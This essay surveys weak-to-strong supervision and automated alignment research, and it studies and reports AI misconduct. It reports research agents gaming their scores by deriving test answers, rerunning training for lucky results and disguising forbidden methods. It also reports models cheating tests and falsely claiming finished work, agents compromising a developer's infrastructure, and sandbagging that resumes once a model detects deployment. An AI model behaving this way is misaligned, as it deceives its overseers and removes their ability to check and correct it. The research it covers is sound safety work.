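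A model could exploit a grader on every task without having any aim that extends beyond the task. But such a model already adjusts its behaviour to what the grader can detect, so it would need only a lasting aim to become selective in the sense of the example. Whether long reinforcement learning produces lasting aims is an open question, and the 2023 experiments could not address it because they used only base models.

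Developers could instead elicit a judge from the base model first and use its verdicts as the reward from the start of reinforcement learning, which keeps the plan's original order. But the trained model would keep improving while the judge stayed the same, so the gap between them would widen.

### Weak-to-strong deception

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether students misbehave selectively. It defines weak-to-strong deception as behaving well in areas the weak supervisor knows while misbehaving in areas it does not. In the paper's illustration, a strong model detects that its supervisor does not recognize amphetamine, then misbehaves when asked about methamphetamine.

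The main task was to pick the more harmless of two replies. A small model learned this from 4,000 correctly labelled pairs and then labelled another 4,000 for the student. The researchers kept a further 4,000 for testing. The first experiments used models from the GPT-2 family and two larger OPT models, the bigger of which had 6.7 billion parameters. Each student trained in three versions:

- **No conflict:** it learned only from the supervisor's labels.
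- **Explicit conflict:** training also rewarded it for favouring the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way.
- **Implicit conflict:** it also learned from 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons of helpfulness, a goal that sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

Yang and colleagues then looked at the questions a student got right without the conflict and wrong with it, which they call the conflict tax. They count a question as known to a model if, after training on correct labels, the model gives the right reply a probability of at least 75%. The deception score is

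DS = (conflict-tax questions the strong model knows and the supervisor does not) / (all conflict-tax questions)

If the conflict makes a student fail 100 questions, including 40 that only the strong model can answer, the score is 0.4.

The scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. They were higher with more capable students and lower with more capable supervisors. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained text-generating models directly on preferences. In that setup, the training data showed the student which reply the supervisor preferred but not the supervisor's confidence. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive weaker ones.

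The score measures where the errors fall, and they could fall there without any intention to deceive. Let *w* be the probability that the supervisor gives to the harmless reply, and *s* the probability that the student gives to it. In the explicit version, a student that favours the harmful reply has the loss

L = CE(s, w) + 0.5 · CE(s, 0), for s < 0.5

For a single question, this loss pulls the student towards s = w / 1.5. If the supervisor is 90% sure of the harmless reply, the pull is towards 0.6, so the student switches back to the harmless reply and the extra reward stops. If the supervisor is only 60% sure, the pull is towards 0.4, and the student stays with the harmful one. The switch happens at w = 0.75, which is also the main threshold below which Yang and colleagues count a question as unknown to the supervisor. A hesitant or mistaken label does less to counter a competing objective,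 so ordinary training would concentrate the failures on questions the supervisor does not know, even in a student with no notion of having a supervisor. This explanation does not depend on the two numbers matching, since Yang and colleagues found similar patterns with other thresholds.

The rise with capability could have a similar cause. A stronger student can answer more of the questions its supervisor cannot, so more of its failures will be on such questions. Yang and colleagues thought this explained only part of the rise because, with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, the score grew faster than these questions' share of the test. But the score can grow faster than that share without any change in the student's tendency to deceive. Suppose the supervisor cannot answer half of the questions, and all failures are spread evenly over that half. If the student goes from being able to answer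 20% of that half to 60%, the questions that only it can answer go from 10% to 30% of the test, while the deception score rises by twice as many points, from 0.2 to 0.6.

Yang and colleagues also looked for deception when there was no conflicting objective, by comparing students trained on weak labels with students trained on correct ones. They found the same pattern but called it ambiguous, because mistakes in the weak labels could also explain it.

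They tried two remedies. Training only on labels that were correct and confident did not lower the scores. They took this as a sign that students infer the gaps in their supervisors' knowledge in some deeper way. Removing the other labels may also leave nothing to counteract the second objective on questions outside the supervisor's knowledge. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model lowered the scores somewhat.

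The result still matters for safety, because a model trained to be both harmless and helpful may lose harmlessness mostly where the supervisor cannot notice. The result is evidence about how competing objectives interact with weak labels, but only very weak evidence that the students were hiding anything.

### Models that hold back

Later researchers studied concealment more directly by training models to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. Because the researchers planted this behaviour, they knew it was there and could test whether further training removed it.

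*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) includes a result similar to the example of the 600 questions. When people cannot judge even the outcome of a task, developers may have to train the model on tasks they can verify and hope the improvement carries over. The paper warns that this can fail because a model could do well wherever it suspects it is in training, for instance when an answer is easy to verify, and continue to sandbag elsewhere.

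Emil Ryd and colleagues found more encouraging results in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026). They trained models to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to recover their full performance using weaker supervisors. Combining supervised finetuning with reinforcement learning did this reliably. According to the abstract published by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit the reward instead of improving, and finetuning alone left some ability hidden when the supervisor was much weaker. A plausible explanation is that a sandbagging model rarely produces good work for reinforcement learning to reward until finetuning makes such work common enough.

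The success depended on the model being unable to distinguish training from deployment. Models that could tell the difference were able to perform well during training and resume sandbagging afterwards.

This suggests that supervising all 1,000 questions imperfectly might sometimes be better than supervising only 600 well, because the model would have no unsupervised questions to recognize. Weak labels would penalize frequent lying but would hardly affect rare lies. Suppose the labels on the 400 hard questions are right 60% of the time and the errors are random. An honest model that knows every answer agrees with about 240 labels, and one that lies on all 400 questions agrees with about 160. A model that lies on only 20 agrees with about 236, and chance could easily produce a difference that small from the honest model.

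The Decoder, a technology news site, listed several limits of Ryd and colleagues' study in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. The sandbagging came from narrow finetuning, so it may be more superficial than deception a model develops by itself. The tasks were short and single-step, whereas a long research project offers many more chances for subtle sabotage, such as reading the wrong data file. The tests also did not distinguish deliberate sabotage from unintentional failure. Experiments with planted behaviour can show what happens if ordinary training produces models that hold back, but not how often it does.

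### Traits that pass through harmless data

Supervision can also go wrong when every label looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then finetuned a student model on those numbers, which contained no reference to cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes showed the same obsession, answering, for example, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

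Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues, also in 2025, showed it in a small Google Gemma model. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of finetuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. If this is right, developers may be able to avoid the effect by finetuning differently. OpenAI does not disclose how its finetuning service works, so outside researchers cannot easily test the explanation on the GPT models.

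Human supervisors are unlikely to pass on traits in this way. The risk is greater when one AI system labels data for its successor, as in bootstrapping, especially if the two are closely related. A selective model could supply 600 correct labels and still influence the next model's goals, and checking the labels would not reveal the influence. Yes-or-no labels carry much less information than long sequences of numbers, which should make such transfer harder. The probabilities that Burns and colleagues used as labels carry somewhat more information than yes-or-no labels.

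### Testing a method against a scheming model

In his December 2023 post on combining the two approaches, Radhakrishnan proposed a test for methods that must work even if the model is scheming. A red team produces copies of the untrusted model that try to undermine a proposed method. The blue team, which proposed the method, must show that the method still performs well when used with these copies. He calls this a meta-level adversarial evaluation because the red team searches for models that defeat the oversight, rather than questions that make a model fail.

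The red team's task is easy in the example of the 1,000 questions. It trains a copy of the model to be honest on the 600 labeled questions and dishonest on the other 400. Any method that uses only the model's answers and the 600 labels then has the same evidence it would have if the model were honest. If the method looks for the concept most salient to the model, the red team can train the copy so that the wrong concept is the most salient.

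A commenter under the post expected that no weak-to-strong technique could do well in such a test, but that some scalable oversight techniques could. The commenter therefore thought scalable oversight was the more reliable response to AI systems that subvert supervision whenever they expect to get away with it. If better tools let the supervisor check 800 questions instead of 600, the supervisor will catch a copy that lies on the additional 200, however the red team has trained it. The advantage shrinks if the tools depend on help from the same untrusted model.

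Radhakrishnan himself argued in the post that the test is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong techniques. Some of them examine a model's internal representations, and the red team can defeat these only if it is allowed to shape those representations freely. He thought real scheming models were unlikely to have that much control over their internals. The test also assumes that researchers will make little progress in understanding how training shapes generalization, although that progress is the purpose of weak-to-strong research. He still did not see how anyone could become very confident that these techniques would work on scheming models, but he did not think this was fatal.

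His reply gives a good reason not to reject a method just because it fails the test, but it leaves open what evidence would justify trusting one. Ryd and colleagues ran a milder version of such a test, in which they trained models to sandbag but did not give them every means of defeating the later training. Weak supervision succeeded as long as the models could not tell when they were being trained. An unrestricted red team would submit a copy that could tell, so the result does not contradict the commenter's prediction. For actual systems, much then depends on how well a model can tell which work people can check. A model that writes both short scripts and million-line programs could make a good guess from length alone.

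## AI agents research weak-to-strong supervision, 2026

The 2023 plan was for an AI system to take over alignment research. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried a small version of this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with weak-to-strong training as the research problem. They used AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, start experiments and decide what to do next. They gave the agents a weak supervisor and a strong student and had them search for training methods that raise the student's PGR. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote both this study and the 2023 paper.

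The problem is outcome-gradable, meaning a program can score any proposed solution against known answers. Most alignment problems can't be graded this way, and Anthropic acknowledged in its summary that it had deliberately chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation.

### Nine agents and a score

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Both models are small enough that a finetuning run takes less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. Their main task was to get the student to predict which of two chat replies is better, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

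Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, a simple form of unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best PGR they reached was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. They could read one another's findings in a shared forum and copy one another's code. The researchers removed all correct labels from the workspaces, so the agents had to send their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing costs, the best PGR was 0.97.

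The comparison favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in about 110 hours, roughly a seventh of the agents' time. The people also only tuned known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. The result is good evidence that agents can improve a great deal on a careful application of existing methods, but it does not show that they invent better methods than people would with the same time and freedom. At $22 an hour, the agents may be useful even if they don't.

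The starting directions also made a difference. Nine agents that weren't given any soon converged on a few ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They still reached almost three times the human score. Agents did worse with a fixed workflow than without one, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had used small tests to check whether an idea's main assumption held.

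### Deciding which labels to trust

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One that reached 0.78 is the easiest to follow. It estimates how far to trust each weak label, then replaces the label with a probability that also takes the strong model's own opinion into account:

1. It asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several differently worded prompts and showing the replies in both orders. With three wordings and two orders, this gives six measurements of how strongly the model leans towards reply A or reply B.
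2. For each pair of replies, it records the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average leaning, how much that leaning varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on pairs with those characteristics. Without correct answers to count the errors, it chooses the error rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
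4. It combines the label and the strong model's leaning by Bayes' rule, and moderates the resulting probabilities where they are uncertain.
5. It finetunes the student on these probabilities. The student's new predictions then help it re-estimate the supervisor's errors and recalculate the labels. It does this twice.

If *y* is the better reply, *w* the weak label and *x* the pair of replies, the calculation in the fourth step is

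P(y | w, x) ∝ P(w | y, x) · P(y | x)

The last factor is the strong model's preference, and the one before it describes the supervisor's errors. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor picks B for 40% of such pairs where A is better and 60% of those where B is better, the probability of A falls only to 61%, and the student learns to prefer A despite the weak label. With a more reliable supervisor, for which those rates are 10% and 90%, the probability of A falls to 21%, and the student learns to prefer B.

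The confidence loss of 2023 also mixed the weak label with the student's own prediction, but the weights were the same for every example. Here the weights depend on the example, so the student can depart from the weak label on hard pairs and still learn from it on easy ones. But the method has no independent way to check which label is correct. If the strong model's initial preference mostly reflects which reply is longer, the method will treat many of the supervisor's correct labels as errors.

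The method that scored 0.93 relies even more on the strong model. It searches inside the network for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. The weak labels determine which end of that direction means "better" and help select examples for a short round of finetuning. The method then makes small random changes to the student's weights and favours those that make the student's answers confident and independent of the order of the replies, which requires no labels. Finally, it averages 16 students trained this way. Averaging would probably also help students trained on correct labels, so part of the gain may disappear if the strong ceiling is also measured with averaged students.

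### Unlimited attempts at the test

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn something about the correct answers from each score. The test set therefore served as a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods, and no longer gave an unbiased measure of the winner. Suppose 100 versions of a method all have a true PGR of 0.80, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best of the 100 will typically score between 0.92 and 0.93. Nobody has published how much of the 0.97 is due to such luck, but luck is very unlikely to account for most of the rise from 0.23.

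Some agents exploited the score more directly. In mathematics, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and relied on that instead of the supervisor. In programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the score useless as a measure of supervision. Other agents repeated training many times and kept the run that happened to score best, or worked out some of the correct test answers from changes in their scores.

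None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten for hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents just used their attempts more carefully. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score. They also ran the main search on chat replies because that task was harder to game.

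The mathematics and programming tasks had separate, harder test questions drawn from other sources or difficulty levels, but methods that took shortcuts by exploiting patterns in the training data did well on those too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### From chat to other tasks and to Claude

The researchers tested two methods that the agents had found using chat replies on mathematics and programming. They could adjust a method's settings but not add or remove parts. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which was still double the best human-tuned result for programming. The other method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in programming. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before fine-tuning, which were much poorer on code.

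The mathematics score is the best evidence that the search found more than peculiarities of the chat data. The code results are less reassuring, because both methods had looked excellent on chat and the harm from one of them could be seen only by checking against an answer key.

The team also tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure and a dataset about which chat replies are more helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* gives this method a PGR of 0.78, which was not the agents' highest score, although Anthropic's summary calls it their "most effective" method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the best. The failure is therefore little evidence about whether the highest-scoring method would have worked.

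Wen and colleagues trace the problem to the first step of the method. On the production data, the base model had only a weak preference between the two replies. If it gives each reply a 50% chance, Bayes' rule always favours the one the supervisor picked, provided the supervisor does better than chance, so the method cannot change any labels. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's preferences because they only asked it to answer "A" or "B" immediately. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences, but they had not tried this.

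That explanation is plausible, and one unsuccessful trial does not show that the methods work only on small models. But this was the study's only test on a production model, and it gave no sign that the results carry over. Wen and colleagues warn that agents tend to find tricks specific to the models and data they work with. Conversely, reinforcement learning and learning from examples in the prompt mostly did not work on the small models but might work on larger ones.

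### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) and concealing uncertainty. The study did not repeat the April experiment, and it is not an independent check either, since two of its three authors had worked on that experiment.

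For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a model with between two and seven billion parameters. They had up to 48 hours, and each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Three to five public benchmarks measured the failure. For each benchmark *b*, the researchers calculated the share of the safety gap closed:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

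This resembles PGR, but the upper limit is a perfect score of 1 instead of what the model achieves with correct labels. The agents had to raise the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when improvement is uneven. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, it scores zero.

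The researchers also made the score harder to game. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. Other copies of Claude then checked the code against the paper and the rules, which forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model. The evaluator disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

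According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the failure. On another benchmark, which the agents had never seen, the top method for each of the ten failures outperformed the untrained model. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in almost all comparisons using Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. When the agents optimized against just one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so humans made an important contribution by choosing several different benchmarks.

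For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the human researchers could not test and revise their proposals, which was a serious handicap because an idea that helped on two benchmarks and failed on a third scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so chance inflates it somewhat.

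In Anthropic's figures for deception, the agents' advantage depends heavily on which human results they are compared with. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. Chen and colleagues see the experiment as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would then refine them.

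Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents different human ideas did not help either. This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting directions sped up the search. It may be because the April directions were vague, while the August ones were specific proposals that the agents had to implement first. All the August agents had also read the same survey of published research, so none worked without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers.

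A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The monitor and the agents were the same model, so they may share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to show such intent, but it does not assume that this will be true of later models.

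The study appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Another version's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the results better. Benchmarks are only a substitute for behaviour in real use, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also could not measure damage to abilities outside their three capability tests, and agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

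### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

One part of the August study comes closer to the 2023 plan, in which each AI system helps align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The capability gap was small, since Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

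Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used around 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. That solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This went much better than the April trial on Sonnet 4, but that trial tested whether a method found on small models would work on a large one. In August, the agent searched on the production model itself, so its method didn't have to transfer from one model to another.

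The comparison with the released model also overstates the agent's performance. Sonnet 5 optimized its data against Petri, which was also used for the final scores. In the experiments on small models, the agents never optimized against Petri, so it was a proper test. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already been trained on some alignment-related data, and the released version had to meet many requirements besides these ten. The result therefore does not show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's alignment training.

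Sonnet 5 proposed training data, and an audit with predefined criteria tested whether the data worked, so Sonnet 5 was also not a weak supervisor in the sense of the 2023 experiments. If a much more capable model learned to recognize the audit, or misbehaved in ways the audit did not cover, Sonnet 5 could raise the model's score without improving the behaviour that matters. Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made the model more aware of being tested, which addresses part of this problem as long as they can measure that awareness.

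### From gradable problems to the rest

Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would open up problems that are not outcome-gradable. Anthropic gives the example of scoping research projects, where no program can look up whether a plan is good. The argument has four steps:

1. Agents find a good weak-to-strong method on tasks with known answers.
2. The method also works on other tasks and on much more capable models.
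3. Developers use it to train a strong model to judge research plans, from the imperfect judgements of a weaker supervisor.
4. That model's verdicts then provide a score for agents that write research plans.

The April study strongly supports the claim that agents can find such methods when they have a score to improve. The evidence that the methods generalize is mixed, with good results in mathematics, weaker results in programming and no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4. The argument also depends on training a judge for research plans and using it to direct other agents, but the study tested neither.

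Even the mathematics and programming tests do not show that a method works without an answer key. If the researchers used correct answers to adjust the settings, the scores reflect help that nobody will have when judging research plans. A more reliable test would fix the method and its settings beforehand, apply them to a new task, and use the correct answers only once, to score the result.

In May, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute raised a broader objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They cite the April study as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents optimize a measure that people have chosen. People still have to judge whether the results extend beyond the experiment. In alignment research, many such judgements are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear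 criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Their objection applies to the step from known answers to research plans. Suppose developers want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to score, and hope that the skill carries over. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn their flaws, and developers who cannot evaluate the new experiments have no direct way to find out. The same difficulty arises if they train a model to judge research plans. To know that a weak-to-strong method had worked on the judge, developers would need a reliable way to evaluate research plans, which the method was meant to provide.

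Using the judge as a score would also bring back the risk that models learn to exploit an elicited reward. The April agents found several unintended ways to raise their score even though it was calculated from correct answers. Wen and colleagues recognize part of this problem and expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without exploiting.

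For now, people can still check the agents' work. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's view that judging research is easier than producing it, at least for methods that come with code and a numerical result. Wen and colleagues expect cases that are harder to check if developers reward agents only for outcomes, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

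Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could test the missing steps without waiting for superhuman systems. Researchers could use tasks that experts can judge but the supervisors cannot, as in sandwiching, or research projects completed after the model's training data ends. For example, a judge trained on weak ratings of old project plans could predict which projects succeeded, and researchers could compare its predictions with the outcomes. Projects that nobody pursued would have no known outcome, so this test would cover only some of the plans the judge would later have to rate.

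## What happened to the plan, 2024 to 2026

Under the 2023 plan, developers would align the first AI able to do alignment research, check the result, and only then give the system a large amount of compute. Leike wanted such a system mostly finished by mid-2026. AI systems began doing a large share of AI research in 2026, so his schedule for capabilities was fairly accurate. But the alignment work fell behind, and the team responsible for it had disbanded two years earlier.

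### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Within days the company dissolved the Superalignment team, ten months after announcing it, and said it would fold the work into its other research groups. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for quite some time. He said his team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". People familiar with the team gave Fortune a similar account of the promised 20% of compute. Sutskever made no such complaint in public and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

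Several of the people behind the original paper continued the work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month to lead a team on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which was roughly the old plan. Burns and Kirchner also moved to Anthropic. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024.

The team's break-up ended the four-year deadline and the compute pledge, but it is not evidence against any of the plan's premises. Leike's argument that automation would favour alignment research needed a commitment like the compute pledge, because a company without one can put nearly all of its AI labour into capabilities research.

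The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025), a survey of the field, estimated that only 2 to 20 full-time researchers were working on the topic. This estimate is rough and probably leaves out people who do related work under other names. For instance, the survey's list of papers does not include *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which Burns and Leike co-wrote. The survey also described a more modest theory of impact. Researchers would find techniques that supervise more capable models better than RLHF does, and track whether those techniques fail as capabilities grow. This would help keep stronger systems aligned and show where weak oversight fails. The theory does not involve an automated alignment researcher, so the research could be useful even if nobody builds one.

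### How much research AI does now

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organization were putting in 3.1 working days for every human working day.

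The agents still needed a lot of help. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it could also do alignment research.

Anthropic released its own figures later that month, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

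*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated them. The 26% is therefore a model's estimate of its own contribution, and could be too high or too low.

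METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked more closely from August to October, using internal data and interviews with staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the details. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this estimate very uncertain. In informal polls, employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because a faster individual does not make a whole company equally faster.

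Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. According to his summary of the findings, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

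OpenAI likewise writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Much of alignment research depends on such choices.

### How developers aligned these systems

If weak-to-strong research had worked as hoped, developers would now be using it to align the models that do research. There appears to be no published evidence that they are. This conclusion is based on research papers and company posts, so evidence could still turn up in system cards, the long safety documents that accompany new models. Companies also keep much of their training secret and may use such methods without saying so.

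The closest published case is the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which brought no measurable gain. Anthropic thought the trial's simple scoring might partly explain the result, but the method still has not succeeded on a production model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a reward model trained without human labels that worked about as well as one trained with them. That was also an experiment, not an account of how Anthropic trained a model it released.

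The companies do describe post-training followed by close monitoring. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's models learn through reinforcement learning to be helpful, honest and harmless. When the finished models work as agents inside the company, a monitor examines every action before it takes effect. According to Mint, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

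This is a practical form of scalable oversight, because software lets a few human reviewers oversee more than they could alone. But blocking an agent's dangerous command does not show whether the agent has reported its research honestly. Weak-to-strong training was an attempt to find out whether such reports are honest.

The models' behaviour suggests that current techniques fall short even where people can check the work. Bowkis and colleagues cite two examples from the developers' system cards. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples.

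In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Step 2 of the plan, in which developers align the automated researcher with the best techniques they have, had therefore not succeeded for these agents. The requirement they violated is much easier to supervise than the soundness of alignment research, because people need no superhuman knowledge to see that agents should not compromise their developer's infrastructure.

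The record on step 3, in which developers check the result, is mixed. OpenAI discovered the breach only after it happened. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, extended its monitoring, and began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI does not report using weak-to-strong methods on these agents, so the incident does not count against those methods in particular. Burns and colleagues expected human feedback to break down when people could no longer judge a model's work. But developers were still having trouble with work that people could judge, which suggests that the plan underestimated this easier part of the job.

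In a series of lectures in November, Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, drew a bleaker conclusion from the year's incidents. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarizes his argument that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks developers can't yet count on any of the proposed remedies.

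### Trusting the researcher

A model that might cheat on a programming test is hard to trust with alignment research. Filan raised a version of this objection with Leike in 2023, when he asked what would be left to solve once people knew how to align a system capable of doing that research.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered the charge of circularity at length in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He adopts Leike's idea of a minimum viable product for alignment, meaning AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and may be easier. People might manage to align a system at their own level but not one far above it, and would then need the first system's help to go further. On this account the plan isn't circular,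 as long as building the first system is easier. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, though he accepts that others could dispute this.

Carlsmith says a scheming model would change the situation, because it could sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas. It might do so only in alignment research while helping readily with everything else. Developers could hope that scheming does not arise in the models they use, try to detect and prevent it, or try to get good research out of a scheming model anyway. Carlsmith calls the last option "quite scary", and it would require very reliable ways to judge the research itself.

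Such ways exist for some tasks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that developers can give even untrusted AI systems problems with a numerical result that is easy to verify, such as making a model harder to jailbreak. People would then be free to decide which numbers are worth improving. This reply works well for the kind of problem Anthropic's agents solved in 2026. But the whole plan depends on whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, and frmsaul concedes that this question is hard to turn into a number.

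In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that disaster is more likely to come from poor work that nobody recognizes as poor than from a scheming model. In his scenario, a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence, receives a convincing solution, and builds the superintelligence. This can happen without the AI having hidden aims, because it has learned to produce work that satisfies its users, and they cannot tell that the solution is wrong.

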